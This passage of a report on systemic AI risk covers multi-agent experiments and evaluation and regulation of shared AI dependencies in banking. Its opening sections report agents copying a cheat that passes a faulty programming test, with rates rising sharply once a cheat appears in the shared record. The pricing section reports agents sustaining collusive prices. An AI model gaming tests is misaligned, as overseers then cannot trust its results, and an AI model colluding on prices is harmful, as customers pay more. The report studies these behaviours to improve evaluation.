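| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

Someone who tested the model alone would have reported 7 per cent and might have considered the model fairly safe. Vaid concludes that tests of leading models should let agents see other agents' graded work.

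In many of the experiments, Vaid planted a cheat in the record and watched how a single agent responded. A developer could run the same test on one model at a time. The results are therefore good evidence against testing a model with an empty record, but weaker evidence against testing models one by one.

In the opening round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, not to the presence of other agents. Of 68 lone agents given the same sentence, 30 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated.

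Models varied greatly in how readily they copied an accepted cheat. When the record held one instead of none, GPT-4.1's rate of cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent, GPT-5.6 Luna's from 44 to 96 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17 to 58 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The spread of cheating also depended on the task. A third of the agents in the large networks worked on a different problem, and none of those 3,055 agents cheated. On the problem where cheating spread, it reached 30 per cent of agents after three rounds, or 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the original cheat in most of the experiments.

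It is uncertain how often this happens outside the laboratory. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among a group of agents through a message board. But agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have influenced them less than it appears.

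These experiments show how much a test result can change when the model's surroundings change. They are not examples of causal chains without model misbehavior, because every agent that cheated broke an explicit instruction. Other experiments have found similar differences when every agent follows its instructions.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) provides useful names for sorting these experiments. Its 17 risks include mismanagement of shared resources, tacit collusion (keeping prices high without an agreement) and herding. The list draws on earlier research and imagined scenarios, so it doesn't show how likely each risk is.

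### Sharing a resource

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which each agent had one job and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A had failed and then recovered, but its outdated status report still listed it as down. In the main comparison, nine agents had one round left. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. The researchers showed every agent a true record of a job that A had just completed.

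If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

The group can therefore complete eight jobs, for example if seven agents choose A and two choose B. But agents based on four of the five models nearly all chose A, so they completed about six jobs and left B idle. Agents based on the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 on average.

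The other four models would have scored almost full marks on a test of whether an agent acts on correct evidence about A. The loss came from nine agents making the same sensible choice. Because they couldn't see one another's choices, their best independent strategy was for each to pick A with a probability of about 0.74. No model reached the 7.4 jobs that this would have completed on average.

The researchers then added a random number to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. Either all nine agents in a group received the same number or each received a different one.

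| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.0 jobs | 5.1 jobs | 7.3 jobs |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Across all its groups, Sol chose A 160 times out of 216 when the members of each group shared a number and 158 times when their numbers differed. Individual choices alone would have shown almost no change, but the groups with different numbers completed two more jobs on average because their members made different choices at the same time.

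Even so, tests of individual responses predicted the group results well. Ezaki and colleagues estimated how often each model chose each server in 11 batches, then used those rates to predict the number of jobs completed in a twelfth batch. Where choices varied at all, the predictions were off by about 0.06 jobs on average. A developer could do the same if they knew the capacity of each server, the number of agents and what each agent would see.

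Those facts are about the deployment, and they can determine whether a tendency does harm. When all nine agents choose A, they waste two places. If there are only six agents, or if the nine can try again in another round, the same behaviour wastes nothing.

Group size mattered even more in an experiment reported in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked three models to write strategies for users who wanted to benefit either themselves or the whole group. The same models then turned the strategies into code, which made it possible to run games with up to 256 players.

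In one game, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, that regrows if they don't take too much. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever mix of users they served. In groups of 64, they achieved only about half of the possible benefit, even when every user wanted to help the group. Strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini could still do well in large groups if every user wanted to help the group.

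Willis and colleagues also simulated users who copied the choices of more successful users. They scored each game from 0 per cent, the worst possible total, to 100 per cent, the best. The forest game settled at 91 per cent in groups of four and 15 per cent in groups of 64. In another game, players could contribute to a common fund that doubled the money and shared it equally. That game settled at 65 per cent in groups of four and 4 per cent in groups of 64.

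The rules of the fund explain part of that fall. In a group of n, a player who contributes £1 gets back £2/n, which is 50p in a group of four but only about 3p in a group of 64. People would also be tempted not to contribute, and the experiment included no human players for comparison. Willis and colleagues do cite a real-world example of the problem, in which AI companies' web crawlers took down some small code-hosting sites by sending them too much traffic while collecting training data.

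### Setting prices

Pricing agents can harm customers while doing exactly what their owners ask. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, to run competing sellers. In a preliminary check, the agents set prices within 5 per cent of the most profitable price for a seller with no competitors. The researchers then had them compete, telling some ("patient" sellers) to maximise long-term profit and others to care only about the present.

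| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two, one with less data on its rival | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The patient sellers often explained their choices as a way to avoid a price war. A test with two sellers would have underestimated the problem in a market of three and greatly overestimated it in a market of five. Mixing model sizes didn't help, since a large and a small version of the model still kept prices 21 per cent too high. The main patterns also held for GPT-5-mini, although telling it to avoid collusion changed its behaviour.

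How a company connects a model to its market can matter as much as the model. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two set-ups. In one, agents saw the full history of prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every period. They kept prices well above cost. In the other, agents saw a summary of how profitable their own prices had been and updated their pricing plan every 25 periods. Competition then pushed prices down towards cost.

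To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a similar market. Prices stayed high when the agent gave a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price. Prices fell most when the researchers hid the rival's price or replaced the full history with a summary. They ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The results still support their conclusion that an auditor can't judge a pricing agent from its prompt and underlying model alone.

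### Trading in simulated markets

Herding can make market prices more accurate. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market in which some traders used language models and others traded at random. The models acted alike because they were correcting the same pricing error. As they replaced the random traders, the price moved closer to the asset's true value for all three model families tested.

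*Machine Spirits* (2026) found that some other models pushed an asset's price up to 14.9 times its true value. When all the traders used the same leading model, prices generally stayed close to that value. But bubbles could form even when the models prone to them were in the minority. A bank that tested its own trading model in a market full of copies might therefore get a reassuring result that didn't hold when the model traded with its real competitors.

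*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) combines the two kinds of test. It measures how language models trade, then feeds those decisions into a market simulation to find how many similar agents it takes to cause a crash. This is a good use of model-level results, but the answer also depends on how accurately the simulation represents the other traders in the market.

### People, small worlds and prompts

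None of these experiments covers a complete indirect chain, because they leave out the steps outside the AI systems. The server experiment has no customers waiting for their jobs, and the pricing experiments have no regulator who might step in.

Researchers could use language models to play the missing people, but models are often poor substitutes. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), human groups usually finished a game with some of their shared resource left, while groups of language models tended to use it all up. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), even the strongest models matched people only modestly when compared with 20 datasets of human behaviour. A simulation of the payments failure with models as customers could therefore produce a panic that real customers would avoid, or fail to produce one that they would cause.

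The simulated worlds are also very small. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studied seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource. More sophisticated groups overloaded it more often than simpler groups when it was scarce, and less often when it was plentiful. But the agents used tiny language models, such as GPT-2, only to predict the next number in a list of past demand, and separate code turned each prediction into a choice.

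The simplest group in Johnson's comparison also had an unfair advantage. Its agents in effect tossed coins weighted so that average demand exactly matched capacity. Some of the group's success under scarcity may have come from that weighting rather than from its simplicity. Johnson argues that small models are realistic for cheap devices that have to work offline, and reports that larger models did even worse in the same kind of game.

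Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how agents behave. In another part of the server experiment, agents knew that server A might recover but had no evidence yet that it had. Ezaki and colleagues gave them the same out-of-date figures in either a short report or a more detailed one. Among Claude Haiku 5.5 agents, 1.4 per cent tried server A after the short report, compared with 99.3 per cent after the detailed one.

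This sensitivity makes it risky to apply a percentage from any of these experiments to a real company, and it is also a reason not to treat cooperation as a fixed property of a model. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) argues that evaluations should instead specify the environment in which the agents interact. A finding deserves more trust if it holds when the model, prompt and group size change. By that standard, the wasted server capacity is fairly convincing, since it appeared in all five models, though not always for the same reason, while the 22 per cent rise in prices is much less convincing.

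A bank could apply the same standard to its fraud model by running it with simulated customers and varying how many of them try again after a payment is held. Testing the model can't show how many real customers would try again, but the bank may be able to estimate this from its records of earlier outages.

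## Testing the system around the models

A *system-level evaluation* tests or measures AI models together with the people, suppliers and infrastructure around them. A bank can do part of this from its own records, such as estimating how customers will react to a held payment, but it can't see the queues at other banks or find out whether its rivals' backups run in the same data centre. Most of the methods come from banking, aviation and software engineering, and few organisations have yet used them on AI.

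| Method | What it measures | Who holds the data | A link it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency mapping | Which services need which suppliers | Firms and their suppliers | Two vendors use the same cloud region |
| Stress test | How firms would cope with the same imagined disaster | Regulators, from firms' answers | Every firm plans to switch to the same backup |
| Shut-off drill | How much work people can do without the system | The firm that runs the drill | Clerks no longer know the manual method |
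| Monitoring of real use | What people ask AI to do, and how much they hand over | AI developers | Staff stop doing the work themselves |
| Incident and near-miss reports | What went wrong, or nearly did | Firms, then regulators | Many small failures have one cause |

### Finding the shared supplier

Inspecting firms one at a time finds many problems. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the European Central Bank's latest review found weaknesses in cybersecurity and technology at 92 per cent of lenders. But that figure doesn't show whether the banks have the same weaknesses. To find out, someone has to combine the banks' supplier lists and look for suppliers that appear repeatedly.

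The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors combined the registers and in November 2025 named 19 suppliers, including the largest cloud companies, as critical.

Britain has relied more on surveys. In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the three most common suppliers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms reported and 44 per cent of the model providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reported that by 2026 firms were using AI from outside suppliers in 53 per cent of their most important AI systems. A survey like this measures concentration, but it can't show whether two banks that use the same cloud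 company also depend on the same data centre.

On 20 October 2026, power failed in a single zone of Google Cloud's London region, and customers of Revolut, HSBC, Lloyds and other banks had trouble with their accounts. King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, also lists Barclays. Only three months earlier, the Treasury had designated Google Cloud and three other cloud providers as critical to the financial sector. Identifying the right supplier was not enough to stop a failure in one zone from disrupting several banks at once. A more useful map of dependencies would name the zone and list the services that stop if it loses power.

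*Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) contrasts Revolut, whose app and cards were still partly degraded at 5 p.m., with Monzo, which has built a completely separate backup bank. Monzo said in 2024 that its main systems ran on Amazon's cloud and its backup on Google's. If that was still true in October, the power failure threatened Monzo's backup rather than its main service, and customers would have noticed nothing.

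### Giving every firm the same bad day

In a *stress test*, a regulator describes one disaster to many firms and asks each how it would cope. For the Bank of England's cyber stress tests, firms supply data and attend workshops. The Bank and the firms then work out the effects on services, finances and public confidence.

The FCA and the Ministry of Defence recently ran a similar exercise with about 120 leaders from finance, government and defence. In the scenario, attackers faked satellite navigation signals across a region, damaged several subsea cables and attacked the computers at a cable landing station. According to YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026), FCA head Nikhil Rathi said on 1 December that many plans firms had made on their own failed once the simulated attack began. Firms understood their own weaknesses but were less confident about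 the ones they shared with competitors. Afterwards, the FCA asked firms to check whether their backup provider could cope if many others turned to it at once.

No firm can find that sort of link by itself. The scenario was a deliberate attack and didn't centre on AI, but an accidental failure of a shared AI provider would put the same pressure on backups. The result is also only a general impression. The FCA has not published how many plans failed or why, and Rathi was using the result to argue for faster preparation.

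Several newer exercises relate more closely to AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's 2027 stress test will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models. An industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider in October 2026, and the authorities planned a December rehearsal of their response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that G7 finance ministers have approved their own discussion-based drills.

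People in such exercises mostly describe what they would do, and they may not be able to do it in practice, so real failures are a useful check. Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, used confidential data to study a cyberattack that disabled a technology supplier to many banks for several days. Contingency plans at the banks and the supplier more than halved the direct disruption to payments. But banks that expected to receive those payments ran short of cash, and some had to borrow, including from the Federal Reserve, or draw on their reserves. A test limited to the supplier's own customers would have shown that the plans worked fairly well, but it would have missed the effects on the banks those customers were due to pay.

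### Turning the system off

A *shut-off drill* turns off a working system to test whether the fallback works. Netflix made the idea famous in software with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to build services that can survive the loss.

American securities firms and exchanges hold a joint test every year in which they operate from backup sites. Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Conducts Successful Industry-Wide Business Continuity Test* (2026) reports that the October 2026 test succeeded, though the report is a press release from the organiser. These tests use practice orders rather than customers' money. They provide stronger evidence that the connections work than that tired staff could keep a market running for a week.

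Published results from switching off an AI system are rare. The closest example is the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, in which experienced doctors did about as well after they stopped using AI as they had before they started. The trial tested individual skill, not whether a whole hospital could manage if every AI tool stopped at once, which would also involve schedules, records and spare staff.

Firms also need a backup system to switch to. CeFPro Connect reports that regulators are urging financial institutions to consider "bare-metal" backups, which run directly on a firm's own machines and stay disconnected from its other systems. Disconnecting a backup protects it from cascading failures, but if the firm copies a faulty update onto it, both systems will fail from a common cause.

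### What developers can see

AI developers can detect a change in people's habits long before anyone needs the fallback, because they have records of what users ask for. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a complete task, instead of working on it with the AI, had risen from 27 to 39 per cent in eight months. Such records would have shown a similar change as the pension office's clerks stopped checking claims themselves.

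The figure is an early warning at most. People may hand over tasks they never knew how to do, or use the time they save to practise something harder. The group of users also changed between the earlier and later months. A developer can't see whether an office has cut its staff, and usually can't see what its users do with a rival's model. To detect the loss of a fallback, someone would have to combine the developer's records with the employer's, for example by comparing how much work each team hands over with how well it does in a drill.

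Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million conversations showed that developers can look for harm in real use without waiting for complaints. But the study covered only harm to the person in the conversation. Such records would not show a fraud model delaying a stranger's rent payment.

### Incidents and near misses

Reports of small failures, taken together, can reveal a common cause that no single report would show. In 2025, more than 40 per cent of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA involved a third party, such as a technology supplier. Each firm would have seen one problem with one supplier, and only the regulator could count them together. The count doesn't show how often the same supplier was responsible, and publishing that breakdown would make it much more useful for finding indirect chains.

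A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than accidents, so analysts can learn from them sooner. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report them in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. The regulator usually does not penalise people for unintentional mistakes they have reported.

Reporting can identify a link in a causal chain without anyone being obliged to remove it. NERC investigated the July 2024 disconnection of data centres in Virginia and identified their protection settings as the problem, but a larger disconnection followed two years later, before any binding rule was in place.

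### A design for a payments system

Suppose ten banks that together handle 400,000 payments an hour use the same fraud model. The model normally holds 1 per cent, or 4,000 an hour, and the banks' reviewers can check 6,000 an hour. One night the supplier installs a version that holds 3 per cent. For simplicity, suppose also that every customer whose payment is held tries again an hour later, and that the model holds the new attempt too.

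| Hours since the start of business | Payments held in that hour | Payments waiting | Time to clear them with the old version back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 6,000 | 3 hours |
| 2 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 12 hours |
| 3 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 27 hours |
| 4 | 48,000 | 96,000 | 2 days |
| 10 | 120,000 | 600,000 | 12½ days |

The last column assumes that customers stop repeating payments once the old version returns. Reviewers can then clear 2,000 checks an hour from the backlog. Restoring the old version after three hours instead of ten saves more than eleven days, so the regulator needs hourly figures.

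The central bank could collect five indicators.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | Link it would detect |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments held at each bank | Banks | The new version holds too many |
| Attempts to repeat a held payment | Payment network | Customers try again |
| Time needed to clear the queue | Banks | Reviewers fall behind |
| Money that banks owe each other but haven't sent | Central bank | Trouble at one bank leaves others short of cash |
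| Share of payments that staff completed in the last drill | Banks | Too few people can do the work by hand |

*The threshold.* An alarm based on one bank would sound constantly. Suppose each bank, for its own reasons, holds more than twice its usual share of payments in one hour out of a hundred. If these odd hours are independent, the chance that at least three of the ten banks have one together is

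P ≈ 120 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁷ ≈ 0.00011

There are 8,760 hours in a year, so requiring three banks would give about one false alarm a year. Requiring only two would give about 37 a year, and requiring four would give one in roughly 57 years, so three is a reasonable choice. To screen out brief peaks, the alarm also requires a backlog that would take at least ten hours to clear. Both conditions are met once the faulty update has been running for two hours. At that point each bank has only about 2,400 payments waiting, and its manager could still mistake that for the backlog of a busy morning.

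The official on duty then tells the supplier to restore the old version at every bank. The official needs to already have the legal power to do this, because ten boards of directors would take more than an hour to agree.

In the shut-off drill, all ten banks switch off the model for 5 per cent of their customers for two hours. They do this four times a year, on a morning the central bank chooses with one day's notice. The banks send half of these customers' payments through the old version of the model, and staff approve the other half by hand, starting with wages, food and medicine. A bank passes if it completes 90 per cent of the payments within an hour. It ends the drill early if fraud rises above an agreed limit.

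The banks have to do this at the same time. If the supplier's engineers need 20 minutes to restore the old version at one bank and can only work on one bank at a time, any bank testing alone would pass easily. If all ten tested together, the last would wait 200 minutes, which is longer than the drill. The results also need to be scaled up carefully, because a bank that needs 30 people to approve 2.5 per cent of its payments by hand would need 1,200 to approve them all.

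A false alarm could happen on the Friday before Christmas, when people spend more in unfamiliar shops and each of the ten banks holds 2.5 per cent of its payments. The backlog grows by 4,000 an hour, and the alarm sounds after five hours. The calculation above didn't predict this because it treated the banks' odd hours as independent, and the season affects all the banks at once. The official waits because few customers are repeating payments and the model hasn't changed for weeks, and the backlog clears over the weekend. Restoring the old version would have done little good and let some fraud through.

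Suppose the banks shorten their queues by letting the model refuse doubtful payments instead of holding them. The share of held payments falls and the backlog disappears, but the same people, perhaps recent immigrants with short financial histories, are refused at every bank and can't pay their rent. No indicator in the table would show this. The central bank would also need to count completed payments and compare them between groups of customers.

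A slow change could also go undetected. If the share of held payments rises by a tenth of a percentage point a month, and each bank defines "usual" by the month before, no bank will ever exceed twice its usual share. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline year would solve this problem, but someone would have to decide which year counts as normal.

### What the law counts as a systemic or catastrophic risk

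Few laws on advanced AI would require anyone to run such a test. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes four levels at which AI can put a whole system at risk, which are useful for assessing these laws.

1. *Single model.* Many organisations rely on one model, so its errors reach all of them.
2. *Multiple models.* Different models fail together, for example because they learned from similar data.
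3. *Model and platform.* AI inside a large platform, such as a social network, creates feedback loops or spreads harmful material.
4. *Model and institution.* AI becomes part of finance, policing or government and creates weaknesses there.

The payments failure belongs to both the single-model level and the institutional level, so the levels work better as a checklist than as a way to sort harms. They still make it easy to see what a legal definition leaves out.

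The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of the word "specific" and conclude, against their own preference, that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. This excludes most of the chains that start with an ordinary model in a widely used product. The banks' fraud model is probably not a general-purpose model, and the payments failure would be no less likely if the model were less advanced. The fraud model also falls outside the Act's high-risk category, because the rules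 for credit scoring exempt systems that detect financial fraud.

Hacker and colleagues also point out that a model can stop counting as a systemic risk when better ones appear, even if people use it exactly as before. They argue that the law should define systemic risk broadly and separately specify which companies must address it. Legislators could then still exempt small firms without implying that their models can't cause such harm.

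The definition doesn't require a single incident, so gradual harm could qualify if it came from advanced capabilities. The *Code of Practice*, which gives developers a recognised way to comply with the Act, includes "compounding effects" and difficulty of reversal among the features of a systemic risk. But it names only four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers have to consider other risks too, though Hacker and colleagues doubt that they will do so reliably.

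They think an older EU law, the Digital Services Act, handles the idea better. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, however advanced their technology, and requires them to assess their effects on elections, public debate and health. It would cover a recommender that works as specified but makes politics more extreme. But each assessment covers only one platform, so it may miss harm that several platforms cause together.

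California's SB 53 is much narrower. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a "single incident" involving a frontier model. The incident must involve the model helping someone create or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A payments failure that cost $10 billion would not qualify if the model had done none of these things. Nor would the gradual loss of a society's manual skills, because it would not happen in a single incident.

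The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 used a similar approach, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also limited a developer's responsibility when another person's actions came between the model and the harm, unless the developer could have foreseen and reasonably prevented those actions. Indirect chains always include a step outside the AI system, often a person's decision. Legislators later agreed with the governor to bring the law closer to California's, so it probably now excludes gradual harm even more clearly.

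| Law | Harm from many models together | Harm without a single incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Only if it stems from the capabilities of the most advanced models | Possible |
| Digital Services Act | Only as part of one platform's effects | Yes |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Only if a developer's model caused or materially enabled it | Only through a weapon or criminal conduct |

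Rules on reporting have similar gaps. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. But for critical infrastructure, the disruption must be serious and irreversible, and the banks could eventually reverse a payments failure. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which do not include an ordinary outage or a queue of held payments.

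A good argument for keeping these laws narrow is that a developer can test whether its model helps to make a weapon, but can't test every way customers might reorganise their businesses. That division of labour would be sensible if someone else were required to do the wider testing.

### Who could do the testing

Since 13 July 2026, British financial regulators have been able to demand information from suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical and to test their resilience. The Treasury began with four cloud providers and later added five more companies, including Bloomberg and part of BlackRock. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, notes that the Bank of England also expects important suppliers to be resilient even if they are not designated. It adds that even a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms.

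The strongest official statement of the problem came from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. In a letter to G20 finance ministers in August 2026, ten weeks before the November outages began, Bailey (2026) warned that advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks enough to undermine confidence in the whole financial system. He urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also told them to expect more vulnerabilities and faster patching, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026).

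Bailey was mainly worried about attackers, and the letter is no evidence that patching caused those outages. But the preparations are much the same for a chain without an attacker. The FSB can't order any of them, so the work falls to national regulators. The FSB told the press in August that it was looking at what steps it could take within its mandate, but FSB (2026) lists none.

By November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) had warned that AI is connecting financial firms more closely through common technologies and providers. It also cited recent incidents as evidence that groups of AI agents are hard to control. No regulator tests hospitals, pension offices and food suppliers for shared dependence on AI in a comparable way, although they often rely on the same few cloud and AI companies as financial firms.

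### Cost, secrecy, responsibility and gaming

*Cost.* Drills take up staff time and can annoy customers. For the payments alarm, the cost is easy to compare with the benefit. Suppose that each year one false alarm persuades the official to restore the old version unnecessarily, and that this lets through £2 million of fraud. The fault tree gave a 1.4 per cent yearly chance of a long payments failure. If the alarm always prevented it, the alarm would be worth having whenever such a failure would cost more than

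£2 million / 0.014 ≈ £143 million

That is a low bar for a national failure lasting more than a week. Collecting the data and running the drills would raise it, as would an alarm that often came too late. The comparison is much harder for chains nobody has described, because nobody can say how much a test reduces their probability. For those chains, it makes most sense to pay for measures that help in many emergencies, such as keeping staff who can work by hand.

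*Secrecy.* Banks don't want competitors to see their failures, and a map of all single points of failure would help an attacker. To address embarrassment, the FCA's exercise let participants use what they heard without revealing who had said it.

For live figures, banks can report a total without revealing their own numbers. Each pair of banks agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. Suppose three banks have 400, 700 and 500 payments waiting. With random numbers of 900, 250 and 600, they might report 700, 50 and 850. Those reports reveal little about any single bank, but they add up to the correct total, 1,600, because the random numbers cancel out. The same method can count how many banks have unusual figures in a given hour.

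Hiding the names doesn't work for a dependency map, which is useful only if someone can see them. A regulator can keep the map on a disconnected system and tell each firm only about its own shared suppliers. That reduces the danger of a leak but does not remove it.

*No responsible party.* Everyone in the payments failure did their job. The British rules hold each bank accountable for the services it buys, and Neely observes that this makes a bank answer for infrastructure it doesn't control and can't easily supervise. A bank can keep its own fallback, but it can't choose how many of its rivals use the same model, so a body that sees all the banks has to be responsible for monitoring that.

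Central banks are the obvious choice for payments. The Bank of England already sets an expectation for how quickly payments should resume after a failure, and it says in its *Financial Stability in Focus* that it will consider setting others. In the United States, responsibility is less settled. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that federal banking agencies have left AI agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. There is no good answer yet for chains that cross from finance into hospitals or the power grid. A national body could do the mapping, but it would need powers that now belong to several regulators.

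Once a measure becomes a target, people game it by improving the number without improving what it is supposed to measure. A bank that knows the date of a drill can cancel holidays and bring back retired staff. Short notice makes this harder, and so does varying which customers and services the drill affects. Penalties for a poor result encourage banks to hide problems, so a regulator could instead penalise false reports and failure to fix what a drill reveals.

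Regulators can also check indicators against data the banks don't control. If banks report short queues while shops report a surge in failed card payments, one of the figures is misleading. A determined bank might still prepare for every likely check, but the drill is meant to encourage some of that preparation, such as training more people to approve payments by hand.
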